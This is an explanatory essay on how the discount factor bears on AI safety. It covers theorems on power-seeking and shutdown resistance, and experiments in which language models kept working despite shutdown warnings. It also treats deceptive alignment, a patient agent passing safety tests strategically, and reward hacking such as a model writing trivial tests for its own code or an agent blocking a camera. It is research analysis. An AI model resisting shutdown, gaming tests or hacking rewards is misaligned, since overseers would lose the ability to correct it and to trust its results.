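Blackwell's argument partly closes this gap. A reward function on finitely many states can be reassigned in only finitely many ways, and each reassignment has a threshold discount factor above which every optimal policy also maximises average reward. Above the highest of these thresholds, the corollary's count applies to discounting agents too, provided no outcomes tie on average reward. But that threshold can be extremely close to 1, as in the coin-flip lottery.

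Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others. Their theorems assume an optimal policy in a finite, fully observed environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and extends the results to many other ways of making decisions.

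### The powerful choice can change with γ

Raising γ can change which actions give an agent more power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which moving down leads to more POWER when γ is near 0, and moving up leads to more when γ is near 1.

A simpler case shows why. From a lobby, an agent can take any of three doorways, but all three lead to the same final room. From a hallway, it has to go through a single passage, which leads to a choice of three final rooms. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best of three draws averages 0.75, so

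POWER(lobby) = 0.75(1−γ) + 0.5γ

POWER(hallway) = 0.5(1−γ) + 0.75γ

At γ = 0.1 the lobby has more POWER than the other state, 0.725 to 0.525. At γ = 0.9 the two values are swapped. A short-sighted agent benefits more from having many options for its next step, while a far-sighted agent benefits more from having a choice of where to end up.

Turner proves a general result for each extreme of the discount factor. At γ = 0, if transitions are deterministic and rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, staying is at least as POWER-seeking as any other action, because waiting doesn't reduce the value of later rewards or close off any options.

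POWER measures the options an agent has, and an agent with γ = 1 can keep its options open indefinitely without taking anything from anyone. A robot that never moves can therefore count as a maximal seeker of POWER, which is very different from what people usually mean by seeking power.

### Why patient agents pay more

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's First Theorem covers cases where the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about whichever it prefers. The Second Theorem suggests that an agent with enough preferences to be useful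 will often have a preference about the button.

In practice, interfering with a button takes time and resources, and one might hope that the cost would deter the agent. The Third Theorem addresses this hope. It describes each possible history by a list of utilities, which are numbers for how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and by the time of any shutdown. Thornley assumes four conditions:

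- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.

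The theorem then applies wherever the agent is patient in two ways. Compared with some baseline history, it would give up e units of utility at an earlier step to gain k·e at a later one, and it would refuse an extra e at the earlier step if that meant losing l·e at the later one. If the agent discounts at a constant γ and the steps are d apart, both conditions hold when k and l are greater than 1/γ^d. For steps ten apart, this threshold is about 1.1 at γ = 0.99, 2.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1,024 at γ = 0.5.

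The proof compares the baseline with a history that is identical until someone shuts the agent down just before the later step. Completeness allows three possibilities.

If the agent prefers the baseline to shutdown, it prefers the patient trade to both. It would therefore rather give up e, stay on and get the later gain than keep e and be shut down (by Transitivity), so it would give up e to avoid shutdown.

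If the agent prefers shutdown to the baseline, it prefers the baseline to gaining e early and losing le later. It therefore prefers shutdown to staying on with the extra e, and would give up e to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent between the baseline and shutdown, both conclusions follow.

A more patient agent will accept a larger sacrifice now for a later gain. To gain 100 ten steps later, an agent would give up at most about 90 at γ = 0.99, 35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 at γ = 0.5.

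Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. An agent with this preference will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step 2, if that lets it find the 101. A discounting agent has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495, so an effective horizon of two steps is enough.

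The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular agent will try to prevent shutdown or to cause it. It also describes what an agent would be willing to give up, so the danger depends on whether the agent ever has a chance to keep running longer by making that sacrifice. In the first of the three possibilities, the agent gives up e in return for both the later gain of ke and continued running, so the theorem doesn't show that it would give up e for continued running alone.

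### Do the theorems support a catastrophe?

The philosopher David Thorstad answered both lines of argument in two papers from June 2026. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but denies that it supports predictions of human disempowerment.

One objection is that the theorems don't establish the premise that the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency, and POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also value other things.

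This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of an AI takeover, but Turner and colleagues present the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources only as a conjecture. The objection also doesn't refute the result about shutdown, which matters because operators need a working off-switch even for ordinary malfunctions.

Thorstad's next objection imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep and which it can never leave. In the corridor example, suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states and the agent can stay in any of them. Only four other places are available, so as γ approaches 1, entering Dreamland is best with probability 1,000/1,004, or 99.6%. If counting states predicts behaviour, then resistance to shutdown is easy to fix by adding states like these. If a sensible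 agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states predicts little, and the original argument is no longer convincing.

The second alternative is more believable, and it undermines the counting argument. The calculation of what staying on is worth still holds, though, because it doesn't count states. It requires only that the agent get more reward from running than from being off (or in Dreamland) and that γ be high enough. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why training would produce an agent with such rewards.

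That explanation is also needed to answer Thorstad's remaining objection, which is that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them is irrelevant. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would favour robbery, but that doesn't make robbery likely, and adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make a crime more likely either. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

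In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to supply the missing account of training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or go to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown and γ is high enough, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of those states produces a reward function that doesn't favour shutdown. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

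Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This criticism seems right, since learning would be useless if none of it carried over to new situations. But it doesn't establish how reliably training carries over to shutdown in particular.

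### Agents that have been asked to stop

In the same paper, Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out requests. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, for example, the dog would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when told to, so his preference depends on whether anyone has made a request.

A shutdown request could change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that cares about outcomes may conclude that continuing would do more harm than good. An agent may also care about obeying, which would violate the First Theorem's assumption that the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it interfered with the button.

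Thorstad doesn't discuss the Third Theorem, which doesn't use this assumption, but a similar reply can be made to it. An agent that minds disobeying would not be indifferent between two histories with the same number of facts found and the same time of shutdown if it had defied an order in only one of them. That violates Pareto Indifference, unless the utilities already account for disobedience.

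Thornley anticipates this kind of reply. An engineer can train an agent not to block a button, but nobody can yet check whether it has learned a general aversion to interfering or only an aversion to the methods that came up in training. The aversion could also be too weak, and it has to be stronger for a more patient agent. If a shutdown is due in 10 steps and disobeying counts as a loss of 50 for the agent, that is enough to stop an agent with γ = 0.9, which would gain 3.5 by staying on, but not one with γ = 0.99, which would gain 90.

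Thorstad answers that engineers need to train this specific aversion into an agent only if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent can be far from perfectly aligned without being that indifferent to what people want. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what values training produces, which neither theorem addresses.

Experiments are of limited help. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to keep answering questions 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading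 models by explaining to them how to shut down.

The models had a task to finish, and some of the resistance probably came from unclear instructions. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would make sacrifices now to run longer, as an agent with a high γ would be expected to do.

### Is a lower γ a remedy?

Thornley considers making agents impatient as a possible solution. Engineers could reward an agent less for facts it discovers later, so that it has less to gain from staying on. He calls this promising but notes that an agent has to be patient to be useful.

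No constant γ makes an agent ignore a distant shutdown but pursue an equally distant project, because the discount formula gives both the same weight. If both are 100 steps away, that weight is γ¹⁰⁰. At γ = 0.9, an agent will give up a reward of 1 now for the project only if the project eventually yields more than about 38,000. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 2.8 is enough, but the agent would also give up as much as 37 now to prevent the shutdown.

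A low γ can still work for short tasks. If every task yields its reward within five steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 gives each reward at least 59% of its full weight. When rewards never exceed 1 per step, the agent would give up at most 9 units of discounted reward to avoid being shut down on the next step. Its operators then need to ensure that the agent would always lose more than 9 units by interfering with a shutdown. With γ = 0.99, the loss would have to exceed 99.

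Thornley says the key question for this approach is whether people can keep what the agent actually loses by interfering above what it is willing to give up. That is hard to guarantee for an agent that might discover an unforeseen way to interfere with little loss, or an opportunity worth far more than 1 per step.

Thornley suggests that an agent that ignored everything after the next step would seem to be "flailing wildly", because each step lasts only as long as one action. Training with γ = 0 is nevertheless a serious proposal in AI safety for agents whose immediate reward comes from a person judging each action.

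Another option is to give up Completeness. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but chooses at random whether to extend that time. Unlike an impatient agent, it can still plan carefully within a long history.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. An agent that chooses at random between collecting 1 coin in a short history and 100 in a long one averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The loss is worth accepting only if resistance to shutdown is a real danger, so how much performance a designer should give up also depends on who is right about the theorems.

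### A proposal to ban long-term planners

If patience makes capable agents dangerous, a government could restrict patient agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also call for mandatory reporting and for controls on the resources needed to build such agents. The co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

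They favour a ban over safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of reward per step by behaving well during a 100-step test, and passing would bring it B extra units per step from then on. Behaving well is worthwhile if B is greater than γ⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.999, 1.7 at γ = 0.99 and about 38,000 at γ = 0.9. A patient agent that can recognise a test therefore has a reason to pass it, whatever it plans to do afterwards, while an impatient one would rarely have such a reason.

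There is no clear sign that any government has adopted the ban, but academics have continued to discuss regulating agents by what they can do on their own. *Position* (2025), which cites Cohen and colleagues among those concerned about existential risk, argues that regulators should classify AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

An inspector could at least observe such sequences. A legal limit on γ would be much harder to enforce, because a developer could meet it by making each step longer or by choosing immediate rewards that already reflect distant consequences, as in Pitis's construction.

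## Since 2019: short-sighted training as a safety measure

A developer who wants an impatient agent can train it with γ = 0, so that every update depends only on the immediate reward. The previous section's calculations imply that such an agent would give up no immediate reward to prevent a later shutdown or to pass a safety test.

Some AI safety researchers hope that short-sightedness would rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well in training so that its developers deploy it with those goals intact. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes this as sacrificing reward now for reward later, which an agent with γ = 0 should never do.

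However, γ is a setting of the training algorithm, while the hope concerns the agent that training produces. In myopic training, only the immediate reward reinforces an action. An agent has myopic cognition if it doesn't act for the sake of later outcomes. For example, a chess pupil whose coach rates each move immediately may still learn to think ten moves ahead, because that is how to find the moves the coach rates highly. Xu and Hubinger say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but isn't sufficient for it, and that the precise meaning of myopic cognition is unclear.

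### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even in a problem with only two actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use content recommendation to motivate this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by making them easier to predict. The second method improves predictions only later, so a myopic algorithm should never learn it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the environment but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

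The test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At every step the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 0.5 more reward immediately, whatever it did on the previous step. But an agent that always defects receives −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates receives 0. Cooperating is therefore better when γ is above 0.5, and defecting is better when γ is below 0.5. The designer wants the agent to defect in this test, because defecting shows that it is ignoring the future.

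Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, at γ = 0. These agents almost always learned to defect.

They then added population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps, PBT replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. The rewards were unchanged and each learner still used γ = 0, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often cooperated.

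A similar test with supervised learning showed the same pattern. A program had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, and a bad guess about one made the other less variable later. Programs trained the ordinary way did not make bad guesses to get this later benefit, while programs trained with PBT often did.

### How a myopic learner comes to cooperate

Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is that PBT evaluates learners over a longer time than REINFORCE does. REINFORCE compares two actions on the same step, where defecting earns more. PBT compares whole learners, whose rewards also depend on their own earlier actions. In this game, a learner that cooperates with probability q earns an average of (q−1)/2 per step, from −0.5 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation, so PBT favours cooperators. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced PBT with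 a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

With PBT, though, cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when the outer loop uses a single reward. The proposed explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its present reward tends to be higher.

Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 because it cooperated on the previous step, so PBT copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy earns 0.5 for the same reason, while the original earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues say this cycle then repeats. But by their own reward table, both defectors earn −0.5 on the third step while the cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts replacing the defectors with cooperators. Either way, PBT rewards learners partly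 for the situation they are in, which their earlier actions created.

Even without an outer loop, correlation can mislead a learner. The researchers also tried Q-learning at γ = 0, with the agent exploring on 10% of steps. The agent estimated each action's value by averaging all the rewards it had received for that action. If both rows of the table came up equally often, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that is mostly cooperating usually cooperates after cooperating, and one that is mostly defecting usually defects after defecting. This pulls the estimate for cooperating up towards 0 and the estimate for defecting down towards −0.5.

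In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. The rewards suggest why the two estimates stay close. While the agent cooperates, an occasional exploratory defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent switches to defecting, earns −0.5 on every step after the first, and soon switches back. Estimates of −0.07 mean that about 7% of its cooperative actions followed a defection and 43% of its defections followed a cooperative action. Since it must switch equally often in each direction, it cooperated about 86% of the time, which is within the observed range.

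The result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation and the rest in constant defection. The agent always learned to defect unless it started with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and its first step followed cooperation. Once learned, cooperation could last through runs of 50,000 steps, compared with the usual 3,000. Q-learning at γ = 0 can therefore end up far-sighted by accident, but this experiment gives little reason to think that is common.

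The PBT result matters more in practice, because developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), an essay that collects arguments about how myopic training could fail, treats this kind of tuning as a weak outer loop. It is unknown whether this tuning selects strongly enough to produce far-sighted behaviour.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to a copy before PBT next compares scores. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5 reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor because PBT ranks the learners against each other.

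This brought cooperation close to the level without PBT, except with 10 learners and T = 1, when agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also worked for Q-learning, where no agent ended up cooperating most of the time.

It failed in the setting that motivated the work. The researchers simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whichever type of article the recommender put at the top, and those who liked what they saw used the service more. With PBT, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Recommenders trained with PBT changed their readers more than ordinary ones of equal accuracy did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

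Context swapping slowed learning when used without PBT, and it didn't noticeably reduce the changes when used with PBT. The researchers attribute this to the copies becoming different from one another. Once one copy has mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, a recommender that moves between them has to behave differently in each. Real groups of readers also differ, so context swapping may be least useful with real readers, where designers most need it.

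### The button and the next episode

An agent can also behave far-sightedly while caring only about its present reward. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next one. A far-sighted agent would not press it, but an agent with γ = 0 should. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses the button, because refusing, like deception, gives up reward now for more later.

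Now suppose the agent knows it is one of a series of agents that all reason alike. If they all press, each gets 1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, totaling −9. If none presses, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessor to have made the same choice therefore won't press, even though it doesn't care about its successor. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality.

Refraining can look better even if the agent's choice doesn't perfectly match its predecessor's. Pressing gains 1, so refraining looks better whenever the agent's estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed is more than 10 percentage points lower if it refrains than if it presses. The Q-learning agent at γ = 0 did something similar without reasoning about it, because its averages reflected a correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated before.

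Whether this is a mistake depends on one's theory of rational choice. In causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action brings about, and nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against copies of itself and never wonder which step it is on. Causal decision theory meets most of their requirements but not the last, that the agent should never change how it decides. On many of these problems a causal agent does worse than agents that use other decision theories, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

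Uncertainty about the time step leads to the same behaviour through more ordinary reasoning. Suppose every agent that presses the button after step 1,000 receives a penalty of 10, and an agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, its immediate expected reward for pressing is 1 − 10p. If p is above 10%, it should refrain, even if it cares only about immediate reward. By analogy, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in training because of what it would gain if it were deployed.

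Doubt about whose action is whose has a similar effect. In another of Xu and Hubinger's examples, Alice and Bob each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped. Each player then expects 0.5 when one cooperates and the other defects, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does, even for someone who cares only about this round.

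Training works against some of this because, as *Non-myopia stories* notes, gradient descent penalises any bargain with other agents that lowers reward in the current episode. In the original button example, an agent that presses the button always scores 1 more than an agent with the same predecessor that doesn't. But this penalty ends when training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that reward-seeking models might respond to incentives that people outside the AI project set up remotely.

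Myopia also doesn't determine an agent's goal. A short-sighted agent could have the goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, much as a suitable choice of immediate rewards made an agent with γ = 0 go right in the two-loop example. So proving that an agent is myopic would not prove that it is safe. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because a goal like "do well in training" is more complicated than most of the goals developers train for.

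### Goals that outlast the episode

Discussions of myopia often use a looser standard than γ = 0, calling a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that this leaves "episode" undefined. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the time span over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. This can differ from the intuitive episode, the unit the developer has in mind. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, for example, the designer meant agents to optimise a single step, but population-based training (PBT) pushed them to optimise over more than one.

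A model can also end up caring about what happens after the incentivized episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could happen. A long-term goal might arise on its own and later give the model a reason to do well in training, or training might produce the goal because models with such goals try harder to do well.

*Non-myopia stories* illustrates both with an agent rewarded each day for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight", so if training favours simple goals, the agent may learn the one with no time limit, and a long-term goal will have arisen on its own.

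The other route begins with an agent that has come to care only about blue stamps. If it is short-sighted, it passes up other colours and scores badly. If it wants blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour during training so that training doesn't change its goal. The far-sighted agent then gets more immediate reward, so even a perfectly myopic training signal favours it. This argument, which the essay credits to Evan Hubinger, depends on the agent understanding its own training and on training producing long-term goals more easily than it corrects the goal itself.

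The stamp collector and the button show that γ = 0 is compatible with a far-sighted agent, but neither is an experiment, so they don't show how likely training is to produce one.

### Who has to look ahead?

A myopic agent can handle long tasks only if its immediate reward reflects later consequences. A person's approval can provide such a reward. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and most later proposals for myopic training use some version of the idea.

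Richard Ngo argued against this approach in 2020, partly on practical grounds. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, but a myopic supervisor has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. In Go, ordinary training only requires recognising a won game, while approval-based training requires judging how good each move is. Training a superhuman player by approval therefore requires a supervisor that already understands superhuman moves.

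He also doubted that the safety benefit was real. Write M(s,a) for the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. For any M and any γ, an ordinary agent with the reward

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

has M as its optimal action values, where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the supervisor in the two-loop example approves of each action according to its optimal value at γ = 0.9, the formula turns that approval back into the original rewards, so a myopic agent and a far-sighted one both go right. If planning ahead helps one of them to find good actions, Ngo argued, it helps the other too.

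*Non-myopia stories* gives a version of his point in which an agent adds features to a program and a person scores each one by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent scores well if it learns to predict user numbers and chooses features accordingly. It then picks actions for their long-term effects, even though each reward arrives immediately.

A supervisor who predicts far enough ahead may also be open to manipulation. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example of Ngo's in which an agent plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. A supervisor who reads the propaganda to judge the plan may be persuaded to approve it, but without reading it, the supervisor can't judge the novel's effects as well, and the agent becomes less useful. Ngo expected that predictions detailed enough to guide a difficult engineering project would usually be detailed enough to include the manipulation too.

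The equivalence in his formula holds for any approval, but a supervisor's mistakes have different effects in the two kinds of training. If a reward function overrates a distant state, a far-sighted learner gains by finding a route there, however strange the steps. Under approval training, the agent learns to take a step only if it looks good to the supervisor. This keeps the agent from learning the route only if the supervisor would object to some step on it, or at least see no reason to encourage it. Ngo accepted part of this argument, agreeing that an agent that could later overwrite its reward signal would have a reason to work towards doing so under ordinary training but not under myopic training. However, he thought agents were unlikely to discover such an opportunity by accident during training.

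### MONA: short-sighted learning, far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this argument into a training method and tested it. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It is multi-step if the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

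MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state s, training pushes the agent towards the action a with the highest

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the ordinary immediate reward. The second term, r_A, is the approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what actually happens. In the two-loop example, going left has an immediate reward of 1 and could get an approval of 1.89, while going right has an immediate reward of 0 and could get an approval of 3.20. An agent trained with γ = 0 then goes right, because the overseer's approval already accounts for what follows each action.

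Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval always equals the true value of what follows under the best policy. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of what follows under the expert's policy, which gives them a reason to prefer MONA to simple imitation.

The main theorem about MONA identifies what an agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its present action through that quantity to something it is trained to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the paths end at the action's immediate result, reward and approval, so the agent has no control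 incentive over anything after that.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows directly from the diagram. The theorem wouldn't cover an outer loop like PBT, which selects agents by later rewards and so would add new paths to the diagram. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained agent learns. Even where the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

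### Writing one's own tests

In the most realistic of the experiments, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The loophole is to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer.

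Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same scores, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's later score. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and that the program then passes 60% of thorough tests but all trivial ones. Ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.7 and trivial tests with 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it favours neither.

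The researchers did ten training runs with each method. Under ordinary training, the model generally learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, its measured reward was generally lower and its programs were better. The model also tried trivial tests during the MONA runs but didn't settle on them.

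The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude over several auctions. The agents tried colluding but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so far-sighted training doesn't always find an available hack.

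### Lengthening the horizon step by step

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly in a small gridworld where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can push in two if it blocks the camera first.

The researchers gave the agent an approval signal calculated from the intended behaviour, and varied how many steps of real reward the agent optimised before relying on that signal. The agent pushed in a single box when its horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when its horizon was long. When the researchers added random errors to the approval signal, short-horizon agents began to fail the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with large errors, there was an intermediate horizon at which the agent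 completed the task without blocking the camera.

That gap is encouraging, but a designer has to find it. In this experiment, the researchers knew what the hack was and could see when it appeared. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can detect the hack, so the designer would have to choose the horizon without that information.

Unlike the effective horizon of a discount factor, this horizon is a cutoff, so a reward past it has no direct weight, however large. If the horizon is longer than one step, such rewards can still matter indirectly, because they affect what the agent learns to do on later steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the horizon.

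A longer cutoff doesn't always mean more total reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. For the same reason, they can't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, and then be close enough to complete the hack.

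### When approval depends on results

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on the action's actual outcome. Suppose the overseer in the programming task waits to see how many tests the program passes, then approves of tests that led to a high score. Trivial tests would get more approval than thorough ones, and the agent would learn to write them even with γ = 0. The overseer's approval would pass the later reward back to the earlier step, as a high γ does automatically.

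In a loan-decision task, MONA prevented a hack that ordinary training produced. The hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed model completed the task.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between these extremes. The safest overseer approves only of actions that would help if the overseer finished the task personally. This is restrictive, since people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't carry out. They expect the best choice will often be an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Handing the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans. But a forecaster might correctly predict a high score without revealing that it would come from a hack.

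This partly answers Ngo, because approval can be far-sighted without rewarding the hack, as long as the overseer either doesn't foresee the hack or disapproves of it. This also confirms his practical objection, because the safest kinds of approval make the least use of what actually happened.

The overseer also has to care about the long term. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that current training relies on signals of users' immediate satisfaction and may favour instant gratification over their long-term welfare. If approval is based on such signals, then with γ = 0 neither the overseer nor the agent would take later consequences into account.

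### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward over the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could usually notice and correct, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

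*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, includes myopic training with approval. It accepts the loss in performance and says that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Flattering a user is another example. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and a more capable agent could do more harm in one step. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.

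Far-sighted approval may even encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode when developers train it to pursue long-term ends, whether they use long episodes or short ones "aimed at inducing long-term optimization". MONA with far-sighted approval seems to be a case of the latter. It removes the reward for carrying out a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand, but it may still teach the model to plan far ahead.

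In most real uses, the approval would come from a trained model rather than a perfect overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the camera gridworld. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the difference served as approval. The agent trained with γ = 1 but was still myopic, because the program split its experience into one-step episodes, which left no later rewards for γ to discount.

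| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the MONA researchers had released, and only the third is a new result. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but in most episodes it didn't do the task either. Heath attributes these failures to too little training: the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into a hole has had little chance to learn to block the camera, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

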